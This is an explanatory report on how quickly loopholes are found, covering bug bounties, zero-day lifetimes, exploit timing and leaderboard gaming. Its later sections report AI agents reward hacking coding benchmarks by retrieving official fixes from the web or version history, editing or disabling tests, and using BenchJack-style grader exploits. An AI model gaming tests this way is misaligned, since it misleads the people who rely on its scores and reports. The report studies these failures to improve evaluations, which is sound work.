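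Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts in SCONE-bench, while five agents that Peng and colleagues tested months later exploited none of 22. Opus 4.5 had eight attempts at each contract and the later agents had one, which would explain part of the difference. SCONE-bench also gave agents a million coins, the contract's source code and details of its balances, whereas Peng and colleagues required agents to look up the state of the blockchain and obtain the tokens they needed. If these details matter so much, a benchmark score is a poor guide to how many days a given contract would last, because a real attacker can supply the missing money or information by hand.

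*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) is a larger test based on 541 real attacks. Its exploit task used 200 cases, and the agent was told the flaw's type and which function contained it. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, scored 43.7 percent, based on how much of the original attacker's profit it reproduced, and cost $2.39 per case. It scored 37.5 percent on the harder task of identifying the flaw's type and location without that help, and 23.4 percent at writing repairs that blocked the attack and left normal transactions working.

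Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. Searching for flaws already costs little enough to affect how long an operator has to fix them. The 2,849 contracts that Xiao and colleagues searched came from six months of deployments, or about 16 a day. At $1.22 each, an attacker could have checked every one for about $19 a day. This figure is rough because the contracts were chosen partly by their later trading volume, which an attacker couldn't know at deployment. However, an attacker could wait a few days to see which contracts attracted money.

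Because a search for flaws costs only about a dollar, obscurity no longer gives a new contract much protection. Attackers may have ignored the 47 flawed contracts because nobody thought them worth an expert's time, but such a cheap search makes much smaller sums worth looking for. Developers can buy the same search before launch, when a flaw is still easy to repair. Most contracts are harder to fix after launch. Only 153 of the 541 in Huang and colleagues' collection were designed to let their operators replace the code.

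## What do bug bounties and vulnerability records show?

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders, known as hunters, for finding and reporting security flaws in software. The organisation announces which systems hunters may test and pays for the reports it accepts as valid. Many organisations run their bounties through a platform such as HackerOne, which opened in December 2013. By May 2016, hunters there had reported more than 20,000 flaws that organisations later fixed, and had earned over $7.3 million, according to *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* by Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags. That is an average of about $365 per flaw, although some programmes pay nothing.

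Bounty records are useful because hunters look for flaws to earn money and each paid find has a date. Loopholes in a lottery or market usually become known only after somebody uses them, whereas bounty records include flaws that nobody ever exploited. But the dates show when the organisation paid, not when the hunter found the flaw, and the records leave out the hours hunters spent, the searches that found nothing, and any sales of flaws to criminals.

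### Why bounty finds slow down

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) uses dated records of rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Most of the busiest programmes had a burst of finds within weeks of opening, then a long decline. Across all 35, weekly finds fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the number of weeks since the programme's first reward. On that curve, they drop to 40 percent of their starting level by week 10 and to about 21 percent after a year.

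This decline is slow, and only about 22 percent of the finds on the curve over two years come in the first ten weeks. Some programmes did not follow the curve. Finds at Twitter came at a nearly constant rate, and those at the social network VKontakte peaked months after the start. Time is measured from the first reward, so the data can't show how long the first find took.

The payoffs for individual hunters help to explain the decline. A hunter's chance of reaching k finds in one programme falls as k^−1.85, while the total reward collected rises as k^1.40. Between the first find and the tenth, the chance falls about 71-fold and the reward rises about 25-fold, so the expected payoff, their product, drops to roughly 35 percent of its starting value. When Maillart and colleagues counted each hunter's finds across all programmes, the expected payoff rose by about half over the same range. A hunter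 therefore does better by moving to a new programme than by continuing to search an old one.

Bug hunters seem to move to new programmes as they open. For each new programme that opened in a given month, existing programmes received about one fewer report that month, after allowing for their age, popularity and average bounty. So a programme may receive fewer reports because hunters have left, even if it still has flaws to find.

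New hunters find flaws that earlier ones missed. The number of finds in a programme grew as the number of hunters to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many finds. Part of this may be because programmes with many easy flaws attract more hunters. But Laszka and colleagues describe an experiment that also suggests people find flaws that others miss. Thirty people reviewed the code of a small web application containing seven flaws. None found all seven, but a random half of the group would together have had about a 95 percent chance of finding them all.

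### How long flaws stay hidden

Ordinary software releases, by contrast, often begin with a quiet period before the first flaw is reported, which Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) call the honeymoon. Their paper, *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, covers 700 releases of 38 popular software packages, using flaws disclosed between January 1999 and January 2008. The median time from release to the first publicly reported exploitable flaw was 110 days, with a range of one day to more than three years. In 62 percent of releases, the first flaw took longer to appear after release than the second took after the first. The median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54, and 1.8 for major releases.

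Users report ordinary bugs most often just after release, because they run into the obvious ones straight away. Security flaws show the opposite pattern, which Clark, Frei and colleagues explain by familiarity. People looking for security flaws first have to learn how a system works, and what they learn makes the next flaw quicker to find.

Their main evidence is that releases which reused old code had shorter honeymoons. They also cite a study of the operating system OpenBSD, where 61 percent of the original code was still in place 15 releases and seven and a half years later. That old code accounted for 62 percent of the flaws found. Access to the source code seems to have mattered less than knowing the system. The median honeymoon was 115 days for open-source releases and 98 days for closed ones.

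The honeymoon and the early burst in bounties are compatible. Many bounties cover websites that have been running for years, and the hunters already have experience with similar systems. Measuring time from the first reward would also miss any honeymoon before it.

The 110-day figure could be too high if somebody found a flaw privately before anyone reported it. It could also be too low because the sample included only releases with available vulnerability reports.

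A flaw can stay secret for years after someone first discovers it. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed, and an exploit is a working method or program for using a flaw. The RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) analyzes 207 zero-day exploits that a private research group collected between 2002 and 2016. The group built more than 70 percent of its exploits within 31 days.

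Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon used the Kaplan-Meier method to estimate how long flaws stay secret. A quarter became public within about a year and a half of the group finding them, and a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. The average was 6.9 years. These times are counted from the first discovery, so they measure how long everyone else took to find a flaw, not how long the first finder took.

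Ablon also measured how often other people found the same flaws and made them public. For each interval, Ablon counted how many of the group's secret flaws had become public by the end, removed those, and repeated the count with the new stock. The median share made public was 5.7 percent for one-year intervals and 0.87 percent for 90-day intervals. Over all 14 years as a single interval, the share was 40 percent. The yearly median looks low, because an average life of 6.9 years would mean about 13 percent becoming public each year if the risk were constant. The losses were probably uneven, with a few bad years that had little effect on the median.

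*Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier, 2017) reports much higher rates in a different collection, where 15 to 20 percent of flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android, the rate was 20 percent within 90 days, more than twenty times RAND's rate for the same interval. Many people search Android for flaws, and many of them report what they find. RAND's collection consisted of flaws that one group had kept to itself, and RAND counted a rediscovery only if the flaw then became public.

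Logan Brown, the head of the zero-day seller Exodus Intelligence, also disputed RAND's estimates of how long zero-days last. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, he put the average closer to one year, with a maximum of three. Exodus may have dealt in products that people searched more heavily for flaws, so both estimates could be right for the flaws they covered.

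Rescorla argues that a low rediscovery rate suggests either a large stock of flaws or flaws that are hard to find. If people find flaws in random order, the chance that anyone rediscovers a particular one can't exceed the share of all flaws that people ever find. For example, if a program contains 1,000 flaws and people find 50 of them over its lifetime, the chance of rediscovering any given flaw is at most 5 percent. If the stock is large, repairing one flaw leaves an attacker with plenty of others.

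### How an average time-to-exploit can fall below zero

These lifetimes describe people searching with the tools of 2016 and earlier. More recent figures mostly measure how quickly flaws are attacked instead of how quickly they are discovered. The best-known series comes from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Its mean time-to-exploit is the average time between a flaw's patch and the first known attack using it, regardless of which came first, as Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* explains. SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* gives the early values, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives the latest. Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* uses the same name for time measured from disclosure, and its figures differ greatly from Mandiant's.

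| Period | Mandiant's mean | Flashpoint's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | not given |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | 745 days (2020) |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 518 days (2021), 405 days (2022) |
| 2023 | 5 days | 296 days |
| 2024 | −1 day | 115 days |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | 44 days |

The mean time from patch to first attack can be negative because an attack that comes before the patch counts as a negative number of days. Suppose attackers first use three flaws 60, 30 and 5 days before their patches, and two others 10 and 50 days after. The total is −35 days, so the mean is −7 days, even though two of the five flaws had patches before they were first attacked.

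Time-to-exploit is a poor measure of how long discovery took. In a hypothetical case, a flaw ships in January 2020. An attacker finds it in March 2024 and first uses it on 1 May 2025, and the maker releases a patch a week later. The time-to-exploit is −7 days, but the flaw took more than four years to find. If the maker had needed a month to write the patch, the figure would have been about −30 days, even though the attacker had done nothing differently. A negative time-to-exploit partly measures how slowly defenders notice and repair a flaw.

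The fall from 63 days may also be partly due to how Mandiant chose its cases. Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020), in *Think Fast*, analysed 60 flaws from Mandiant's records for 2018 and 2019. The sample included old flaws if attackers used them in that period, and one catalogued in 2010 was first seen being exploited in 2019. In a sample of 60, a single delay of nine years adds about 55 days to the mean. Mandiant's figure for 2023 could not have included such a delay, because it covers only flaws disclosed that year and was published in 2024. The same bias, called right truncation, made COVID-19 incubation periods look too short. If Flashpoint also groups flaws by year of disclosure, its series has the same problem, since there has been more time for a late first attack on flaws from 2020 than on newer ones.

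Attacks after a patch don't clearly show a speed-up either. In 2023, attackers first used 41 of Mandiant's 138 flaws after a patch was available. They used 12 percent of those 41 within a day, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. In the earlier sample of 60 flaws, attackers first used 42 percent after a patch, including more than a quarter of the sample within a month of it. So they used at least 60 percent of the flaws in that post-patch group within a month, slightly more than in 2023. Both groups are small, so the difference could easily be chance.

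The share of flaws that attackers used before any patch existed changed more clearly, rising from 58 percent in the 2018–19 sample to 70 percent in 2023. Security agencies in five countries saw a similar shift. *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024) reports that less than half of the flaws attackers exploited most in 2022 had started as zero-days, compared with a majority in 2023. Some of this may come from better detection, since defenders who look harder notice more early attacks. After 2023, the mean kept falling even though the number of exploited zero-days stayed below its 2023 level. Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

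### Attackers ignore most known flaws

These averages leave out flaws that nobody attacked, which are the great majority. The security company Tenable counted 63,862 flaws added to the main public catalogue between January 2024 and September 2025, or about 3,000 a month. Only 2.6 percent had published code showing how to exploit them. WithSecure's *Time to next exploit* (2025) reports that in the first five months of 2025, about 15 newly published flaws a month joined the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The two counts suggest that attackers soon used about one new flaw in 200; the rest are censored cases.

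Attackers have an economic reason to leave so many flaws alone. As Allodi, Massacci and Williams point out in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, building a new exploit takes time and money, while reusing an old one takes almost none of either. The old exploit works on fewer machines as users install patches, but a mass attacker should switch only when the extra victims a new one would reach are worth the cost of building it. The researchers predict that mass attackers will prefer flaws that are simple to exploit, will often use just one per software version, and will be slow to add new ones.

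The data come from the security company Symantec, which recorded attacks on more than a million computers. For over two years after a first attack, a second attack on the same computer was more likely to involve the same flaw than a new one. Attackers took three to four years to move entirely to new flaws. Leaked messages from the criminal group BlackBasta show a similar reliance on known flaws. Of the 65 flaws members discussed, 54 were already on lists of flaws known to be in use, according to Flashpoint.

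This applies best to criminals who attack anyone they can reach. Groups that pursue a particular target may need a new flaw to get in. Allodi and colleagues also note that thieves who attacked chip-and-PIN payment cards updated their methods quickly. But for many systems, a long period without an attack may mean only that attackers were still making money elsewhere.

### What AI search has changed

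Most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and organisational failures, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Mandiant did not think that AI was directly responsible for that year's breaches. By the summer of 2026, however, some open-source maintainers were seeing a sharp change in how fast others found flaws.

Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to and from online storage. The project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month, according to a comment quoted in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026), a post from 28 August. The monthly rate rose about 240-fold. Craig-Wood said that about 75 percent of the new reports contained something that needed looking at, which is around 30 in the month, or as many reports as the project would have received in 15 years at the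 old rate.

Rclone is only one project, and some of the reports may be duplicates. Some of the flaws may also have been in new code. But rclone is unlikely to have acquired 30 genuine problems in a month, so many of them had probably been there for years. Few people had looked for them when a search took an expert days. RAND's low rediscovery rates come from that period and may be a poor guide now that many people can run similar models on the same code and find the same flaws.

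AI may also have shortened the time between the first hint of a flaw and an attempt to exploit it. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported that a website began receiving probes about ten minutes after maintainers shared a patch for discussion. Madhavapeddy said probes would normally take a few days to arrive, and that releasing the repaired version within a week or two used to be reasonable. The short interval suggests that programs were watching the project's public code for changes. However, a probe is only an attempt, and whoever sent these could learn from the patch where to look.

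Fixes have not sped up to match. Craig-Wood said the reports had taken a huge amount of time, even with AI tools to sort them and draft fixes. The catalogue numbers that identify each flaw used to arrive in two or three days but now took three or four weeks, so rclone was releasing fixes without them.

### How hunters game the bounty

A bug bounty is itself a live incentive system, and it pays for reports that the organisation accepts. Hunters decide how carefully to check a finding before sending it, but the organisation has to do the work of reading it. Some hunters send in the entire output of an automatic scanner, which includes many false alarms.

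Laszka and colleagues show why it makes sense for a hunter to submit findings without checking them. In their model, a hunter's gain is the bounty times the number of valid findings, minus the value of the time spent searching and checking. Checking takes time but doesn't increase the number of valid findings, so the hunter does best by not checking at all. Suppose a scanner produces ten findings, three of them real, and the bounty is $500. The hunter earns $1,500 by sending all ten, and would earn the same but spend longer by checking them first and sending only the real ones.

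The results on real platforms fit the model. On HackerOne, 54 percent of reports were invalid before the company began filtering them in 2015. The platform opened in December 2013, so invalid reports became the majority within two years at most. On public programmes run through its rival Bugcrowd, 34.5 percent of reports were invalid between January 2013 and June 2015. Some of these reports were honest mistakes, and an invalid report normally earns nothing. The loophole is mild, in that hunters collect the full bounty for their valid reports but leave the checking to someone else.

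HackerOne responded by letting organisations refuse hunters with a poor record and limit how many reports each person could send. The share of invalid reports fell to about 25 percent. In the example above, a rule that 60 percent of reports must be valid would force the hunter to discard five of the seven false findings, which would mean checking about seven of the ten. Under such a rule, some capable hunters will decide that the work is no longer worth it, and the organisation will lose their valid reports along with the invalid ones. Laszka and colleagues suggest paying hunters for accuracy instead, so that each can choose how much checking is worthwhile.

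Language models make this problem harder because they can write a convincing report about a nonexistent flaw as easily as about a real one. Even at rclone, where most reports were useful, about ten of the forty that month were not, and the maintainers had to investigate those too. Filters based on a hunter's record help less when newcomers can use the same models to find real flaws.

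## How fast are leaderboards and benchmarks gamed?

People who build AI models compete for places on leaderboards, public tables that rank entries by score. A high place can win prize money in a contest, or attract customers and investors to a company that sells models. The score often comes from a benchmark, a set of tasks with a way of marking the answers. Entrants learn a little about the marking from each published score, and they can use this to raise their next score without building a better model.

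### How a public score leaks the answers

In a typical contest, entrants make predictions, such as whether each of 12,000 photographs is good or bad. They see the photographs, but the organiser keeps the correct labels secret. Contest sites such as Kaggle calculate the public score from only part of the test set and use the rest to choose the winners. This protects the prize, but entrants can still easily inflate their public ranking.

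Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that works without looking at the photographs:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses, flipping a coin for each item.
2. Keep the lists that score 50 percent or better, which is about half of them.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

A list that scores 51 percent has slightly more right answers than wrong ones, though the attacker can't tell which are which. In a majority vote over many such lists, the random errors largely cancel and the slight lean towards the right answers adds up.

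If the public score uses n items, the gain over guessing after k submissions is proportional to √(k/n). Blum and Hardt don't give the constant, but a normal approximation puts it at about 0.23, so the final public score is roughly 0.5 + 0.23√(k/n). With 4,000 items, as in their test, 100 submissions would give about 54 percent, 400 about 57 percent and 1,000 about 61 percent. Picking the luckiest of 400 random lists would give only about 52 percent. On the 8,000 items that didn't count towards the public score, the attacker's final entry does no better than chance.

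An operator can calculate in advance how long this attack takes. At five submissions a day, 400 submissions take 80 days, but without a daily limit a program could send them all in an afternoon. Kaggle limited how often people could submit and rounded scores to five decimal places, but rounding reliably stops the attack only if it is coarser than about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points here.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows an entrant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Most random lists reveal almost nothing, and each success makes the next one harder. The number of successes grows only with the logarithm of the number of lists sent, so sending ten times as many gains the attacker little.

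When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the ranking barely changed. They also found little inflation in the original scores, so the contest's 200 teams do not seem to have used the loophole much. The teams had little reason to, since the hidden part of the test set decided the final ranking.

The simplest version of the Ladder assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If an entrant had ten accounts, the organiser would therefore need about ten times as many items.

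### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength.

The operators let companies test unreleased models privately and published scores only for models the companies released. A company could therefore submit many versions and release the one that scored best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 private versions between January and March.

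Singh and colleagues found in a simulation that testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. They also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

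Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and open to every company. It put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. It pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It promised to label a company's score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten versions at once.

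The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Feedback on Figure 7* explains that Arena simulated identical submissions, so its 11 points come from luck alone. Singh and colleagues simulated versions that differed in quality, so their 50 points also include the benefit of finding the version that voters like best. Arena considers that benefit legitimate because a good benchmark should help companies identify their best model.

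Luck can also matter more when there are few votes. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way. If these were 95 percent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would look about 20 points better than it was.

Choosing the version of a model that voters like best is a loophole if their votes are a poor guide to general quality. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena questions, but helped little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Willison criticised Arena's first reply for not addressing the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the best score. On balance the practice looks like a loophole, though judging by Arena's figures, luck alone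 probably adds little to a score once enough people have voted.

Nobody has dated the first use of private testing on Arena. Singh and colleagues learned about it in November 2024, when they asked Arena why their own model was getting so few votes, so companies had started within two years of Arena's launch. That same month, Google took first place on the 14th, OpenAI on the 20th and Google again on the 21st. Singh and colleagues argue that Google could hardly have done this without testing several versions at once.

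### Agents that look up the answer

Benchmarks for AI agents give the model itself more ways to cheat, because an agent can run commands and open files. One such benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, launched in August 2024 (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It has 500 tasks based on real bugs in open-source software. The agent gets a description of a bug and a copy of the project from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The benchmark then runs tests to decide whether the agent succeeded.

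The copy also contained the project's version history, which in some tasks included changes made after the bug was reported. An agent could search this history for the official fix and copy it. In autumn 2025, 13 to 15 months after the launch, users of the benchmark discovered that agents were reading these later changes. On 28 November 2025, NIST, the US government's standards agency, described the discovery as recent.

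Successful cheating still seemed rare at that point. *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* describes how CAISI, NIST's AI centre, searched old logs from five models that had each attempted 498 of the tasks once. OpenAI's o3 solved two tasks by finding newer versions of the code online, and the other four solved none that way. Claude Opus 4 opened some later changes in the version history, but never the official fix for its task. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug, including one in which it disabled the failing check.

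Attempts to game the benchmark were more common than successes. All five models edited the test files on at least one task, but the edits had no effect because the benchmark restored those files before scoring. CAISI used a language model to search the logs, and people confirmed the successful cases, but the search may have missed others.

Newer models cheated far more often on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the top models scored between 49 and 79 percent, close enough for single-digit gains to influence product decisions. In June 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own AI models, published an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports that 63 percent of the successful solutions were retrieved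 rather than worked out.

Cursor had another AI agent audit each attempt without telling it whether the attempt had passed. The agent found that Opus had looked up the official fix or the corrected file on the public web in 57 percent of all attempts, and had searched the version history in 9 percent. That history still contained later changes because Cursor's copies of the tasks predated a repair that removed them.

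Cursor then removed the history and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. Opus had retrieved 63 percent of its 637 successful solutions, or about 400, but it passed only about 100 fewer tasks after these changes. It could probably have solved around three-quarters of those 400 on its own.

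The results on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, show how the advantage changed between models.

| Model | Score with open access | Score when sealed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |

With open access, Opus appears to improve by almost 15 points between versions 4.6 and 4.8, but in the sealed version it improves by 6. The answers were just as easy for the earlier model to reach, so the extra increase came from a change in the models' behaviour. The two GPT models show no such increase. Jain also notes that agents tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping.

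Cursor has an interest in these results because it promotes its own private benchmark, though it also published a large drop for its own model. These benchmarks are supposed to measure how well an agent can fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet, so looking up an existing fix defeats their purpose, even if one could reasonably argue that doing so is good engineering.

An agent can also gain from a flawed test without looking for a flaw. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that 28.5 percent would accept an incorrect fix. Across 134 sets of results, models scored about 14 points higher on these tasks than on sound ones of similar difficulty. Some of the extra passes may be honest mistakes that the tests missed. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead,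 but has since estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

### The Berkeley audits

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that an automated agent could get high scores on eight benchmarks without solving any tasks. It scored 100 percent or very close to it on six, about 98 percent on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73 percent on OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*).

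In May, the team published its own paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent reads the benchmark's code to learn how it marks answers, then checks for eight types of flaw that the researchers had collected from earlier incidents. It then writes a working exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official program. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

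In an audit of ten benchmarks, BenchJack found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine. Many of the exploits were simple:

- SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in the same workspace as the agent's code. The testing software automatically loads a settings file with a certain name, and the agent can add one. Nine lines in that file make every test report a pass.
- WebArena, which tests the use of websites, accepts some answers if they merely contain the right word or number. A single answer listing every number from 0 to 999, plus "yes" and "no", passes many of its tasks.
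- NetArena, which tests network management, stored 5,000 questions in a public code repository together with their answers.

Critics objected online that these were ordinary implementation faults that the team could have filed as routine bug reports. They said it was no surprise that a program with control over a computer can change the results it reports. They also said that the audit didn't show models cheating this way on their own, and that any developer who saw a perfect score would investigate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't show frontier models using these exploits in normal evaluations, and that some exploits might be hard for a model to create.

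As the critics rightly say, the audit shows what an agent could do, not how often agents do it. But exploiting an ordinary fault can raise a score as much as an ingenious hack, and models have exploited similar faults without BenchJack. The developers of the model IQuest-Coder-V1 reported a score of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench, but about a quarter of its correct answers came from copying fixes out of the version history. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward hacking in more than 30 percent of evaluation runs.

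Wang and colleagues also tested how easily BenchJack could find new exploits after a benchmark was patched. A coding agent patched each of the ten benchmarks, which stopped almost all the original exploits, and BenchJack searched again. The patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. The patch for SWE-bench Verified blocked settings files by name, so BenchJack put similar code in an ordinary file that the project loaded automatically, and still passed 400 of the 500 tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, where the patch moved more of the grading out of the agent's reach, BenchJack passed 171 of 731.

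### How long the flaws went unnoticed

| Case | Interval measured | Length | How good are the dates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, private versions | launch to researchers learning of the practice | one to two years | upper limit for first use; launch year only |
| SWE-bench Verified, version history | launch to public discovery | 13 to 15 months | launch month known; discovery in autumn 2025 |
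| SWE-bench Pro, retrieved fixes | launch to Cursor's audit | about 9 months | upper limit for first use; both months known |
| SkillsBench, faked results | publication to Berkeley paper | about 3 months | both months known; a demonstration only |
| WebArena, faked results | publication to Berkeley paper | about 34 months | both months known; a demonstration only |

The last two intervals differ by a factor of about eleven, mostly because of when the Berkeley team decided to look for flaws. The same project examined both benchmarks, when WebArena had been public for almost three years and SkillsBench, a test of coding skills, for only a few months. The intervals are therefore weak evidence of how hard the flaws were to find.

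Somebody may have used these flaws earlier without anyone noticing. A perfect score would attract attention, but a five-point gain from cheating would look like a slightly better model. Even the developer might not know about the cheating, because the agent can find the trick by itself during a test. The agent has no stake in the ranking, but it may have learned during training to pass tests by whatever means work.

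The SWE-bench findings also went out of date quickly. An audit of Opus 4.6 alone would have suggested that retrieval hardly affected scores, but that was no longer true two versions later.

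## What makes discovery faster or slower?

How long a loophole goes undiscovered depends on how hard it is to find and how much participants search. In a simple model where each attempt has a chance p of finding the loophole and participants make A attempts a day, the average wait is about 1/(pA) days. If p is one in a million, the average wait is 100 days at 10,000 attempts a day and one day at a million attempts a day.

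Waits vary widely around this average. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In the 100-day case, participants have about a 10 percent chance of finding the loophole within 10 days and a 50 percent chance within 69 days. The loophole has a 5 percent chance of lasting 300 days. An operator who wants to be 90 percent sure of finding it first therefore has about 10 days to do so.

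The model assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Someone who never repeats a failed attempt needs fewer attempts on average. If exactly one of a million possible moves works, checking them in turn takes an average of 500,000 attempts, half as many as guessing at random.

### Why the easy loopholes go first

Most systems have several loopholes, and some are much harder to find than others. Suppose a system has the three below, and the operator closes each one as soon as somebody finds it.

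| Loophole | Chance per attempt | Average wait at 10,000 attempts a day | Average wait at 1 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 day | 14 minutes |
| Medium | 1 in 1 million | 100 days | 1 day |
| Hard | 1 in 100 million | 27 years | 100 days |

At 10,000 attempts a day, somebody will probably find the easy loophole within a few days. After the operator repairs it, the daily chance of a new discovery drops from about 64 percent to about 1 percent, although participants are searching as hard as before. The operator may conclude from the quiet months that follow that the system is sound, even though two loopholes remain.

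Large software systems show the same pattern. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) seeks to explain why testing improves such systems so slowly. If a share E of random tests trigger a particular bug, it has a chance e^(−Et) of surviving t tests, so its expected contribution to failures falls exponentially. But measurements of IBM's mainframe operating systems had shown that a whole system's failure rate falls only as k/t, where k is a constant.

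These two results are consistent if the chance that a test triggers a given bug varies evenly over many orders of magnitude, with about as many bugs between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. After t tests, most bugs with a chance much higher than 1 in t are gone, and those with a much lower chance rarely appear. Most failures therefore come from bugs with a chance near 1 in t, which together produce a failure rate proportional to 1/t. A program that has to run for 10,000 hours between failures therefore needs at least 10,000 hours of testing.

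Brady and colleagues also observe that when a team passes software it has tested to a new tester, the new tester often finds several important bugs quickly, because the first team removed only the bugs that its own kind of testing could reach. The same thing probably happens when a new group of participants joins an incentive system, although the model describes accidental failures and people looking for loopholes don't test at random. A long period without new loopholes shows mainly that the previous group had run out of ones it could easily find.

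Researchers disagree about whether the supply of flaws in a program noticeably runs down. Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding them at a constant rate for years. *Games of Timing for Security in Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Laszka and Grossklags) cites two later studies that found a decline, one of the oldest code in the OpenBSD operating system and the other of bug bounties on HackerOne. A slow decline is easy to miss. If the rate of discovery falls as 1/t, it drops by half between the first year and the second, but by only 17 percent between the fifth and the sixth.

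### Attackers need only one loophole

A defender has to find every usable flaw because an attacker needs only one. The Berkman Klein Center's *Why Information Security is Hard* illustrates the attacker's advantage with an example from Ross Anderson, one of the three researchers behind the 1/t model. In the example, a large program has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours should therefore find about one.

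If the defender tests for 10 million hours, 10,000 times as long, the defender finds about 10,000 bugs. That is 1 percent of the total, so the defender has a 99 percent chance of missing the attacker's bug.

This result depends on the program having a huge number of equally obscure bugs. If it had only one bug, which took 1,000 hours to find, a defender who tested for 10 million hours would almost certainly find it first. The rules of a lottery or a sales bonus are so short that they contain few loopholes, so a designer who searches them seriously has a much better chance than the defender in Anderson's example. A power market's software or a large program is more like the program in that example.

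### What extra copies of a searcher can do

Automated testing gives some evidence of how much extra searching helps. A fuzzer is a program that feeds random inputs to other software to make it crash. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs and estimated how the results would have changed with more machines.

One study found that twice as many machines find the same flaws in half the time. For one set of 25 programs, 512 machines would cut the time from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. The finding follows almost directly from the study's method, because the researchers simulated extra machines by dividing the recorded times and assumed that the machines shared every result instantly.

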